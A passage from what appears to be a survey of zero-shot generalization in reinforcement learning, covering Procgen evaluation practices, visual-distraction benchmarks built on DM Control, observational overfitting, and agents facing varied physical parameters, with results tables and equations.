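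PPG outscores PPO by 0.22 on training levels and 0.21 on test levels, so the gap between training and test scores is nearly the same for both methods. Adding HYPER++ to PPO raised the training score by 0.10 and the test score by 0.15. In both cases, much of the improvement on test levels came with improvement on training levels.

The results behind these averages differ widely between games. In BigFish, HYPER++ raised PPO's training return from 7.8 to 25.7 and its test return from 3.6 to 20.0. The generalization gap grew from 4.2 to 5.7, even though the agent became far better at new levels. In Maze, the training return fell from 8.9 to 6.9 and the test return from 6.4 to 5.2.

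VSOP is an on-policy method that uses dropout to estimate its uncertainty and explore accordingly. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) introduced it and reports better test performance than PPO on eight games, similar on five and worse on three. Jesson and Jiang then gave the agent its last 16 frames instead of one, doubled the network's width and used convolutions that span time as well as space. The result, VSOP-3D+, has the highest test score in the table. They report no training scores, so its gain could come from better learning in general, a smaller generalization gap or both. A smaller version of the same change, with eight frames and the original width, did not help PPO in the same way and made it worse in some games.

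The 2026 result comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, whose method combines several networks and limits the runaway growth of their value estimates. The paper reports a score of 0.39, compared with 0.27 for the original PPO implementation. Klein and colleagues measured 0.26 for their own PPO implementation, and this close agreement makes the two studies easier to compare. The Q-learning method improved most in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, and was less successful in Chaser, Heist and Maze.

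*Impoola* modifies the IMPALA network by replacing each of its final feature maps with that map's average. The largest version scored 17% higher on test levels than the largest standard network, with 35% fewer parameters. With medium-sized networks on easy levels, training scores differed only slightly, and the improvement appeared mainly on new levels. On hard levels, both training and test scores rose. The hard-level results used 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, so they can't be ranked against results from the original hard protocol.

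### Scores that need a separate comparison

Scores from the NeurIPS 2020 competition don't belong in the table, because its agents trained for only 8 million steps and also played the four extra games. Mohanty and colleagues report a mean normalized return of 0.20 for the PPO baseline and 0.61 for the winning team, TRI, which used PPG with data augmentation and adjusted rewards.

The second-place team, MSRL, scored 0.53 with ordinary PPO, L2 regularization, and careful tuning of the network and training settings. The team found no benefit from augmentation, dropout, or batch normalization. Some of a new method's advantage over an untuned PPO baseline may therefore come from tuning.

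Some Procgen scores don't measure generalization. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 200 fixed levels, half easy and half hard, and evaluates them on those same levels. Its results measure how well the agents learned the training set, so they are comparable to other training scores.

Scores can also depend on how an agent chooses its actions during the test. PPO learns a probability for each action, and the agent can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. Keshari tested the same trained agents both ways after 8 million training steps. On new Miner levels, sampling gave an average return of 5.9, compared with 0.6 for always taking the most likely action and 1.2 for random play. In FruitBot, always taking the most likely action worked better than sampling.

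The failure in Miner may occur because an agent without randomness can repeat the same mistake forever. The competition team Gamma saw its agents get stuck this way, while ordinary sampling led to too many deaths. The team settled on sampling with a stronger preference for likely actions, which improved its scores in every game.

Keshari also examined the code behind 12 earlier Procgen studies. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their PPO-style agents, usually without setting this explicitly for the test. Six of the eleven, including VSOP-3D, reported running averages collected during training, which mix results from several versions of the policy. Klein and colleagues tested their agents once at the end of training, so the scores in the table above were not all measured the same way.

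Keshari recommends reporting the score of random play on the same levels, which takes only minutes to measure. In Heist, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.9 on their training levels, compared with 3.5 for random play. On new levels they averaged 3.0, slightly below the 3.2 for random play. These agents lacked the reward normalization that PPO usually has in Procgen, but stronger agents also generalize poorly in Heist. The seven PPO and PPG agents in the main comparisons of Klein and colleagues averaged between 4.0 and 7.6 on the training levels, and none averaged more than 3.8 on the test levels.

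## Distracting backgrounds, colours and camera angles

Procgen's seeds change layout and artwork together, whereas visual-distraction benchmarks change only how the environment looks and keep the task, physics and reward fixed. Most of them modify the DeepMind Control Suite (DM Control), a set of simulated robot tasks built on the MuJoCo physics engine, such as making a two-legged walker walk, balancing or swinging up a pole on a cart, and catching a ball on a string in a cup. The maximum return in each task is 1,000.

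### How a new appearance lowers the score

In contextual MDP terms, these benchmarks use only observation variation. The context affects only φ, the function that renders the state as an image, so each state has the same best action in every context. A policy that can identify the state despite changes in the image can remain optimal.

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, make this precise for policies without memory. The environment turns a state into a picture, and the policy turns the picture into an action. Together they produce an effective policy over states:

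π_c(a | s) = the average of π(a | o) over the pictures o that context c produces for state s

When a context changes only how states look, the return of π in context c equals the return of π_c in the underlying MDP, where π_c is the behaviour π produces when it sees states as they appear in c. Suppose a game character is standing at the edge of a pit, and the network jumps with probability 0.95 when the background is black but only 0.30 when it is purple. Changing the background from black to purple then has the same effect as replacing a player who jumps 95% of the time with one who jumps 30% of the time. The pit itself stays the same, so any drop in score must come from this change in behaviour.

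An agent can ignore appearance without performing worse only if every picture still shows the information it needs. Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023), in *VIBR*, therefore assume a block MDP, in which each picture belongs to only one state. A camera that zooms in until the ball leaves the frame breaks this assumption, and so does a white ball against a white background. Two states that require different actions can then produce the same picture, and even the best policy may score lower. Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, guarded against this by generating many versions of each scene and limiting the camera and lighting changes so that they didn't hide important information.

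A moving camera is also harder for the agent to handle than a new background. The agent can ignore the background, but when the camera moves, the robot's legs appear in different parts of the image and the agent still has to locate them. Dupuis and colleagues note that control is less forgiving of changes to the image than classification is. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after heavy cropping and recolouring, but a pole that tilts by a few pixels may call for a different push, so the network has to respond to some very small changes while ignoring some very large ones.

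### Distractors in training or only in the test

Researchers use "robust" for two different abilities. One is learning a task despite irrelevant visual changes, when the same distractors appear in training and in the test. An agent could do this by getting used to those particular distractors. The other is coping with distractors that never appeared in training, which is a form of zero-shot generalization.

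*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) placed videos behind Atari games and MuJoCo robots. Three benchmarks based on DM Control followed within a few months of each other: DMC-Remastered, by Grigsby and Qi; the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB), from *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020); and the Distracting Control Suite, from the paper of the same name (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021). *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced DMC-GB2, a successor to DMControl-GB.

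| Benchmark | What changes, and how much | Distractors in training | Distractors in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural video | Driving videos replace the black Atari background or the MuJoCo floor | 840 videos | The same 840 videos |
| DMC-Remastered | Any body colour, hundreds of floor textures, landscape photographs, small camera and lighting changes | None | 100 new appearances |
| DMControl-GB | Colours of the robot, floor and background, or video backgrounds, each at two levels | None | New colours or videos |
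| Distracting Control Suite | Colours, camera and video backgrounds, on a scale from barely visible to severe | Present in the main benchmark, absent in a separate test | Usually the same videos, with 30 held-out videos in one experiment |
| DMC-GB2 | Appearance, plus geometric changes such as rotation, at easy and hard levels | None, apart from changes the learning method makes to its own images | New changes |

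### Learning with distractors present

Zhang, Wu and Pineau chose 16 Atari games, mostly with black backgrounds, and replaced every black pixel with the matching pixel from a video of cars. They trained PPO, DQN and two other algorithms on the modified games. The agents failed completely in some games but performed only slightly worse in others. The researchers also tried random noise in four games to find out whether any unpredictable background would have the same effect. In Amidar, a maze game, PPO scored nearly as well with noise as with the plain background but far worse with video. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, none of the algorithms found a good policy with either noise or video.

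On the MuJoCo robot tasks, by contrast, the videos hardly affected performance. The researchers suspected that the agents were not using the image at all. They replaced it with pure noise, and PPO still learned equally good policies. The robots were moving open-loop, like the Brute on Atari, so the researchers left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark. They recommend the pure-noise test for other benchmarks, since an agent can be unaffected by the background because it ignores the whole image, including the parts that matter for the task.

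The Distracting Control Suite sets the strength of each distraction with a number β between 0 and 1. At full strength, the camera can swing by up to 90 degrees and sit between half and two and a half times its normal distance from the scene, and any colour can become any other. The easy benchmark uses four background videos and β = 0.1 for camera and colours. The medium benchmark uses eight videos and β = 0.2, which allows camera angles to change by up to 18 degrees. All distractions are present during training. They stay fixed within an episode in the static version and change from frame to frame in the dynamic version.

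The baselines were soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy learner for continuous actions, and QT-Opt, a Q-learning method developed for robot grasping. RAD crops each training image at random, and DrQ averages over two such crops. The table shows average returns over six tasks.

| Method | No distractions | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
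| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC with RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC with DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

Without distractions, the three methods that crop their images perform about equally well. With mild distractions, they lose more than half their score, and QT-Opt outperforms SAC. On the medium dynamic benchmark, the methods barely beat a "blind" agent whose camera Stone and colleagues pointed away from the scene.

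Distractions also do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. With dynamic distractions at medium strength, QT-Opt with RAD kept 52% of its normal score under camera changes, 91% under colour changes and 83% under video backgrounds. If these effects multiplied, it would keep 39% under all three (0.52 × 0.91 × 0.83), but it kept 13%.

None of these scores measures performance on unfamiliar videos. In a separate experiment, Stone and colleagues trained agents on varying numbers of videos and tested them on 30 others. As the number of training videos grew, scores fell on the training videos and rose on the new ones, as in the CoinRun-Platforms experiment with small numbers of levels. Scores on the new videos then levelled off well below those on a plain background.

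In the main experiment of *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained agents in one, two or three environments with different moving distractors, then tested them on unseen distractors of the same type. They compared DrQ with their own method, CRESP-T. Both crop images, but CRESP-T also trains the network to predict the distribution of the rewards that will follow, given an image and a fixed sequence of actions. The rewards don't depend on the background, so learning to predict them favours extracting only the information that matters for the agent's task.

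| Distractor | Method | 1 training environment | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds | DrQ | 499 | 566 | 635 |
| Backgrounds | CRESP-T | 454 | 680 | 672 |
| Colours | DrQ | 402 | 350 | 378 |
| Colours | CRESP-T | 461 | 560 | 544 |

DrQ improved steadily on new backgrounds with more training environments, but not on new colours. CRESP-T did much better than DrQ on new colours with the same two or three training environments, so its advantage can't come from a larger set of contexts. With a single training background, CRESP-T averaged less than DrQ, but standard errors of about 50 points make that difference uncertain.

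### Training on a single appearance

Stone and colleagues also trained agents on the ordinary DM Control images and added distractions only at test time. Colours did the least harm. The best methods lost half their score at a colour strength of 0.6 or a camera strength of 0.2. When a video was blended into the normal background, less than 10% video was enough to halve the score. Training with distractions improved these results for cameras and especially for backgrounds, but not for colours.

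DMC-Remastered tests only this second ability. A "visual seed" sets the floor, background, colours, lighting and camera, while a separate seed sets the robot's starting position. Grigsby and Qi trained agents on the standard appearance and tested each on 100 visual seeds, with all the visual factors changed and with one changed at a time. The table gives average returns for SAC trained on cropped images, with and without colour jitter, which randomly alters their colours.

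| Changed in the test | Walker: cropping | Walker: cropping and jitter | Ball in Cup: cropping | Ball in Cup: cropping and jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 919 | 925 | 935 | 956 |
| Lighting | 830 | 905 | 919 | 955 |
| Camera | 518 | 460 | 873 | 890 |
| Body colour | 551 | 853 | 261 | 928 |
| Floor | 31 | 535 | 147 | 949 |
| Background | 106 | 240 | 119 | 509 |
| Everything | 28 | 72 | 103 | 322 |

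With cropping alone, a competent Walker agent became nearly useless when only the floor's pattern changed. Adding colour jitter removed over half of this loss in Walker and almost all of it in Ball in Cup, but these agents still lost most of their score when all the visual features changed at once.

DMControl-GB also trains on one appearance. Its easy video test replaces only the sky behind the robot, while the hard one replaces the entire background. Hansen and Wang tested several methods on five tasks, including one of their own called SODA. SODA uses altered images, but not to train the policy directly. Instead, it trains the network's encoder to give an altered image the same internal description as the original, while the policy learns only from ordinary cropped images. The most successful alteration, random overlay, blends the observation with an unrelated photograph:

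altered image = 0.5 × observation + 0.5 × photograph

The photographs come from Places, a collection of 1.8 million pictures of scenes. The comparison below uses the reported scores, averaged over the five tasks.

| Test | RAD | SODA with overlays |
|---|---|---|
| Easy colours | 744 | 891 |
| Hard colours | 568 | 826 |
| Easy videos | 521 | 810 |

On hard videos, SODA also improved substantially on the other methods but remained far from its training performance in most tasks.

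### When the scenery reveals progress

A random video in the background is unrelated to the task, so an agent gains nothing by attending to it. Other irrelevant features predict the right action during training, such as a red barn that stands before a left-hand bend. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) use the term observational overfitting for cases where an agent relies on features of the observation that are unrelated to the underlying dynamics.

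Their example comes from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the agent earns reward by moving right. They trained on 47 levels and tested on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent's decisions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. The agent had learned to associate the clock with its own position in the level, since play unfolds nearly the same way each time. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, probably because they scroll past as the character advances.

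The researchers then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. This was an improvement of only about 10%. The agents may have relied on the clouds instead, and they also faced unfamiliar level layouts.

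To remove the effect of layout, Song and colleagues built artificial environments in which each observation has two parts. One part, f(s), encodes the state the same way in every level, while the other, g_θ(s), encodes it in a way that changes with the level θ. Suppose the state is the number 2 and the right action is also 2. In the training level both parts are 2, so an agent can copy the first part, copy the second or average them and always be right, and training scores can't distinguish the three policies. In a new level the second part might be −2. Copying the first part still gives 2, but copying the second gives −2 and averaging gives 0.

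For a simplified one-step linear problem, they proved that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot fully remove the dependence on g. In longer linear problems, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the size of g. Adding more linear layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though these layers don't let it represent anything new. The researchers attribute this to implicit regularization, meaning that the network's structure steers training towards simpler solutions without an explicit penalty.

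Further experiments tested memorization by showing agents only the scenery, g, which left no general rule to learn. In one such test, the small Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels, the deeper IMPALA network could memorize 2 but not 5, and an enlarged IMPALA could not memorize even 2. The three networks rank in the opposite order for generalization in CoinRun. In the maze experiments with random rewards, by contrast, larger networks memorized more. The effect of network size may therefore depend on whether the misleading information is in the scenery or in the rewards.

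### Overlays and the test they resemble

SODA's agents never see the test videos, but they train on images overlaid with real scenes, and the video test puts real scenes behind the robot. SODA's high score may partly reflect this similarity. Wang and colleagues argue that augmentation in general implicitly builds in knowledge of the distractions to come, which limits its use when nobody knows what will change, so they excluded strong augmentations from their own comparison.

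Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) reason in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* that augmentation should help when its range is wide enough to overlap with the changes in the test. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that DrQ's crops are too limited for DMControl-GB, where good scores require strong augmentations such as overlays.

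Results on different kinds of shift fit this account. Random convolution passes each picture through a random filter, which mainly alters its colours. On the easy videos, SODA averaged 583 with random convolution and 810 with overlays. In DMC-Remastered, colour jitter raised the score on new floors in all six tasks, but it changed the score under new camera positions by less than 60 points in every task and lowered it in four. Cropping, which shifts objects within the picture, seems to do the opposite. Under camera changes in Walker, an agent trained without cropping scored 146, while two trained with cropping scored 518 and 533. Grigsby and Qi suggest that a random crop has a similar effect to a small camera movement.

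Hansen and Wang defend overlays by pointing to the random-colour tests, where SODA with overlays also did well even though a recoloured robot looks very different from a robot blended with a photograph. This counters the narrow objection that overlays work only because the test contains natural images. It is weaker against the broader objection that overlays resemble the test changes, since an overlay also changes the colour of nearly every pixel, and both overlays and recolouring leave every object where it was.

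Another experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to push a cube to a target. The tests used either new colours or video backgrounds, and all of them also changed the camera, lighting and textures. SODA with overlays scored 18.0 with new colours and 13.9 with video backgrounds, while plain SAC scored 7.2 and 0.9. Some of these changes were unlike anything in an overlay, but because they all occurred together, the scores don't show how much SODA helped with the camera.

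The same experiment shows that training on the test distribution does not guarantee a good test score. One agent trained on the same distribution of random colours used in the colour test scored only 7.8 on it. It also scored low in the ordinary environment, at 9.3 compared with 21.3 for SODA, so it had not learned the task well. Varied images make the task harder to learn, and part of SODA's advantage comes from avoiding this difficulty when training the policy.

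Results on DMC-GB2 support the same point for geometric changes. On the hard rotation test, when the walker only had to stand, DrQ scored 268, SVEA (the method of Hansen and colleagues) scored 406, and SADA, the newer method from *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, scored 961. SVEA and SADA both trained with geometric augmentations, so the difference between them comes from how each algorithm uses the altered images. But because both trained with these augmentations, the rotation scores don't resolve the objection about resemblance. Training with overlays alone and testing on rotations would address it more directly.

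### Changing one visual factor at a time

Most of these benchmarks change several things at once, but KAGE-Bench, a two-dimensional platform game, has 34 pairs of training and test settings that each differ in only one visual parameter. Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO ten times on each pair for 25 million steps. The agent saw one frame at a time, and an episode counted as a success if the character covered nearly the whole course. The table shows the average success rate for each group of pairs.

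| What changes | Pairs | Training success | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 |

Filters and lighting did the most harm, although a human player would recognize the same scene under many of them. Under filters, the agents travelled only 12% less far on average but almost never finished, so a score based on distance would have hidden most of the failure. On unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and filters, the trained agents finished less often than a policy that always moves right and jumps, regardless of what is on the screen. That policy succeeds 59% of the time, though it earns a very low return because the game penalizes each jump.

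These figures are based on the highest success rate that each run reached at any point in training, recorded separately for the training and test settings, so an agent taken from the end of training would probably do worse. The researchers also chose the pairs after seeing which changes affected PPO, and they warn that the ranking of factors may differ for other methods.

Some failures may come from missing information in the image rather than a lack of invariance. Distracting figures that looked different from the character did little harm in several pairs, but seven shapes identical to it cut the success rate by 92%. With eight identical shapes, a single frame may not show which one is the character, and so may not determine the state.

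The researchers also tried augmentation on the hardest pairs. Covering random rectangles with colour improved on plain PPO in seven of eight cases, though large gaps remained. PPO with random cropping and resizing failed to learn the game. An augmentation is safe only if it leaves the value of every action unchanged, and cropping probably changes these values here because the agent judges its jumps by where the edge of a platform appears on the screen. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also failed to learn, and Cherepanov and colleagues blame spatial augmentation for this too. That explanation is less certain because those methods are also off-policy, unlike PPO.

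In the background pairs, how well agents coped with new backgrounds depended on which ones they had trained on. On new purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, agents trained on black lost 99% of their success rate, while agents trained on red, green and blue lost 19%. With photographs, agents trained on one image lost about 10% on a new image, and agents trained on three images lost nothing.

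## Varied physical parameters

A new background leaves the best action unchanged, but a change in a robot's mass, friction, gravity or motor strength can call for a different action in a state that looks exactly the same. These parameters enter the transition function T. For a cart on a level track, a simple version is

v′ = v + (k·a − f·v) · Δt / m

where v is the cart's speed, a the motor command, k the motor's strength, f the friction, m the mass and Δt the length of a time step. With k = 10, m = 2 and Δt = 0.1, full power (a = 1) takes the cart from rest to a speed of 0.5 in one step. If the mass doubles to 4, the same command gives a speed of only 0.25. The context here is the triple (k, f, m).

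A policy that has to stop a cart at a mark must adjust to the context, braking earlier when the cart is heavy. In some tasks, however, a policy can ignore the context without harm. If the cart only has to reach the end of the track as fast as possible, the policy should use full power whatever the cart weighs.

Benad and colleagues call contexts overlapping if a single policy that sees only the current state can get arbitrarily close to the best return in every context. They call contexts non-overlapping if every such policy falls short of the best return by at least some fixed amount in at least one context.

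### A motor that may be reversed

Suppose a cart's motor is normal in half of all episodes and reversed in the other half. Each episode has 10 steps, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in which the cart moves right. The track looks the same everywhere, and the agent can't see whether the motor is reversed.

| Policy | Return, normal motor | Return, reversed motor | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
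| Always command "right" | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Choose at random on each step | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Command "right" once, then switch if the cart went left | 10 | 9 | 0.95 |
| See the wiring and command accordingly | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The policy that tests the motor gets one step wrong in half of its episodes. In an episode of 100 steps it would average 0.995 per step, so being told the context helps less as episodes get longer. A wrong step can do much more harm on a real machine, where it may tip a robot over.

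Without memory, no policy can beat 0.5 here. If c is +1 for a normal motor and −1 for a reversed one, the transition function is

T_c(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, c·a)

A policy with a reversed motor therefore earns what its mirror image, which gives the opposite commands, would earn with a normal one. A policy that commands "right" with probability p earns 10p in one case and 10(1 − p) in the other, so the average is 5 for every p. Benad and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy and its mirror image can't both do well with a normal motor, no policy that sees only the current state can do well on average over normal and reversed motors. The proof does not cover policies with memory.

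### An early test of algorithms designed to generalize

By 2018, researchers had proposed several algorithms for coping with changed physics but had tested them on different environments with different protocols. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested some of these algorithms with the same protocol on the same environments, which were four classic control problems (CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum) and two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

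Each environment has a default version with fixed parameters, a random version that draws new parameters for every episode, and an extreme version that draws them from outside the random ranges. The ranges for three of the environments were:

| Environment | Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length and mass | 1 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.5–0.75 or 1.25–1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
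| Hopper | Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper | Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper | Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

In the extreme version, every parameter is out of range at once, so the benchmark never combines, say, an unfamiliar mass with a familiar friction.

Packer and colleagues measured the share of episodes in which the agent reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres. They didn't use returns because returns can change with the robot's weight even if it walks equally well. Their interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. Their extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the success rates for three pairs of training and test versions: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. Agents trained on the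 default version see only a single context, so the score combines the effects of narrow training and unfamiliar values.

The plain algorithms were PPO and A2C, both on-policy. Each also served as the base for two methods designed to generalize. EPOpt trains a policy to handle difficult contexts by running a batch of episodes and learning only from the worst 10%. RL² trains a policy to adapt, using a recurrent network that receives its previous action and reward along with the state. The network's memory lasts for two episodes in the same context, and the researchers scored it on the second, so RL² had a practice episode that a zero-shot test would not allow.

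The table gives average success percentages over the six environments. "Feed-forward" networks have no memory.

| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 46 | 46 | 34 |
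| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22 | 30 | 21 |

The paper's main conclusion is that plain algorithms generalize better than specialized ones. This holds for RL² and for EPOpt with A2C, which mostly failed to learn even the default environments, but not for EPOpt with PPO, which beat plain PPO on all three measures and had the highest interpolation score of any method.

Part of that advantage comes from Pendulum, where EPOpt with PPO always solved the default version and plain PPO never did. Across the other five environments, PPO scores 58 on extrapolation and EPOpt scores 60. The gap is wider on interpolation, at 78 for PPO and 87 for EPOpt, mainly because EPOpt raised the success rate on Hopper from 40% to 81%. That gain is uncertain because the Hopper results varied widely between the five runs.

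Parameter values outside the training range can make a task easier. On MountainCar, A2C succeeded in 84% of interpolation episodes but 90% of extrapolation episodes. Packer and colleagues found that in much of the extreme version, the engine is strong enough to drive the car up the hill in a few steps.

A policy without context information may learn a safer gait instead of adapting to the physics. In videos of HalfCheetah, agents trained on varied physics leaned forward, and those trained on the extreme version took short, stiff steps. This gait was slower but less likely to end in a fall when the motors were unexpectedly powerful.

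### CARL and the case for seeing the context

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) introduced CARL (Context-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning), a library that adds adjustable contexts to existing environments. The library covers classic control problems, two-dimensional physics games, DM Control tasks, the walking robots of the Brax simulator, Super Mario levels and an RNA design task. Of its 145 adjustable features, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward. The experimenter chooses the range of each feature and whether the agent sees all, some or none of the features.

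Even simple environments become difficult when their physical parameters vary. One study trained SAC on the standard Pendulum, which deep RL had solved years earlier, and then tested it with one feature at a time scaled to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. Changing the starting angle and speed did not hurt performance, but changing gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed or the simulator's time step caused many failures. Some of these contexts may be impossible for any agent, so a low return on its own doesn't prove that the policy generalized badly.

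To allow for this, Benjamins and colleagues propose measuring the optimality gap:

gap = the average over contexts of (best possible return − the policy's return)

Because the best possible return is usually unknown, they estimate it by training a specialist in each context. In CartPole, they compared 64 specialists with one general agent that trained on all 64 pole lengths but could not observe the length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower and completed about 40% fewer episodes. Because it had trained on all these lengths, the shortfall came from having to handle them with one policy rather than from unfamiliar lengths.

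The library's paper also proves that an optimal policy is only guaranteed to exist if the policy can see the context. In the paper's example, an action that earns a reward of 10 in the original context earns only 1 when the context changes either where the action leads or the reward at its destination. More generally, if two contexts share a reachable state in which their best actions differ, no single mapping from states to actions is optimal in both.

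This theorem concerns optimal performance by policies without memory. The cart that tests its motor falls only slightly short of the optimum without seeing the context. The theorem also does not apply when the best actions are the same across contexts, or when the observation already reveals the context, as when an image shows the pole's length.

Supplying the context to agents had mixed results. The simplest method is to add its value to the observation as an extra number. In a Walker task where the viscosity of the surroundings varied, agents that received the viscosity learned faster and ended with higher returns. On new contexts, only agents that received the viscosity and no other context features avoided a large drop. Agents that received every feature, including those that never changed, did less well. In Pendulum with varying lengths, seeing the length made no meaningful difference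 on average. Agents that saw it did better in some new contexts but far worse in others.

Further tests on CartPole were equally mixed. Seeing the context helped agents when pole length varied together with the interval between control updates, but agents without it did much better when pole length varied with gravity. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of length and gravity partly cancel out, which would leave little for the agent to adjust. Neither kind of agent reliably handled new combinations of familiar values. A network that receives the context as an added input still has to learn how to use it, and the methods below give it more help with this.

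### World models that see the context

A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen next, so that an agent can practise on imagined episodes. Dreamer is a well-known family of agents that learn this way. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, modified its third version so that the context enters wherever it could affect the outcome:

1. An encoder combines the current observation with the model's memory into an internal state.
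2. The model predicts the next internal state from the current one, the action and the context.
3. From the internal state and the context, it predicts the observation, the reward and whether the episode continues.
4. The policy practises on sequences of these predictions, with the context as an extra input.

Adding the context to the observation suits Dreamer less well, because only the encoder receives observations. An imagined episode has no new observations, so the model has to keep the value of gravity in its memory. If it loses the value, the policy never receives it.

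The experiments varied gravity and pole length in CartPole, and gravity and motor strength in Walker. Agents trained on 100 contexts, except a baseline trained only on the default. In CartPole, for example, pole lengths ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 in training and from 0.1 to 1 in testing. The scores below are for agents trained with both factors varying. A score of 1 matches a specialist trained in a similar context, and 0 matches random play.

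| Task and input | Values outside the training range | One training context | Context hidden | Context added to observation | Contextual world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, images | One | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CartPole, images | Both | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Walker, numerical state | One | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Walker, numerical state | Both | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
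| Walker, images | One | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Walker, images | Both | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

In CartPole from images, the contextual model clearly did better. The Walker results are less clear. With numerical states, the agent that never saw the context extrapolated better, though the contextual model did better when only motor strength varied, scoring 0.67 outside the training range against the other agent's 0.57. In every row of the table, going from one training context to many improved the score more than any later step did.

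Prasanna and colleagues also examined the images the models produced. Given a pole longer than any in training, the contextual model appeared to add extra pixels on top of the longest training pole, while the model with the context added to its observations drew the longest training pole. When given a false pole length, the contextual model also produced images that followed the false value more closely than the other model's did. This suggests that it had learned to represent length separately from the rest of the scene, though the evidence is a handful of images.

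### A Bellman equation for nearby contexts

The method of Chapman and colleagues, which trains in one context and estimates experience from its neighbours, also requires an agent that sees the context. It starts from the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the value of what follows:

Q(s, a, c) = the average of [R + γQ(s′, a′, c)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy takes there. Training on this equation normally requires experience from context c. The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces the true dynamics and reward with linear approximations around the training context c₀. The two equations are identical at c₀ and differ more as c gets farther from it.

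In an environment without randomness, the algorithm, called context sample enhancement, works as follows:

1. Take a recorded step (s, a, r, s′) from the replay buffer.
2. Pick a small random change in the context, such as 0.1 more friction.
3. Shift s′ by the amount that this change would cause.
4. Correct the reward for the direct effect of the context and for the effect of the shifted s′.
5. Label the result with the new context and train on it as if it were real.

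In the earlier example, 0.1 more friction lowered a robot's speed from 2 to 1.96. If the reward is the robot's new speed minus half the friction, it falls by 0.04 because of the lower speed and by another 0.05 because of the added friction. If either part were left out, the agent would learn the wrong value for the new context.

Besides the squared-distance error bound for a fixed policy, Chapman and colleagues prove a bound on the trained policy's return. If that return is within ε of the best under the approximate equation, and the approximate values are never off by more than δ, the policy's true return is within 2δ + 2ε of the best possible true return. The result applies to policies that don't change abruptly from one state or context to the next.

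In a small grid world, the agent walks beside a cliff and sometimes slips, and the context is the probability of slipping. Halving the distance from c₀ cut the error to about a quarter, as the theory predicts. In a version of Pendulum with varying gravity, mass, length and goal, the method consistently beat training on the original context alone, and in some contexts it beat training on real experience from nearby contexts.

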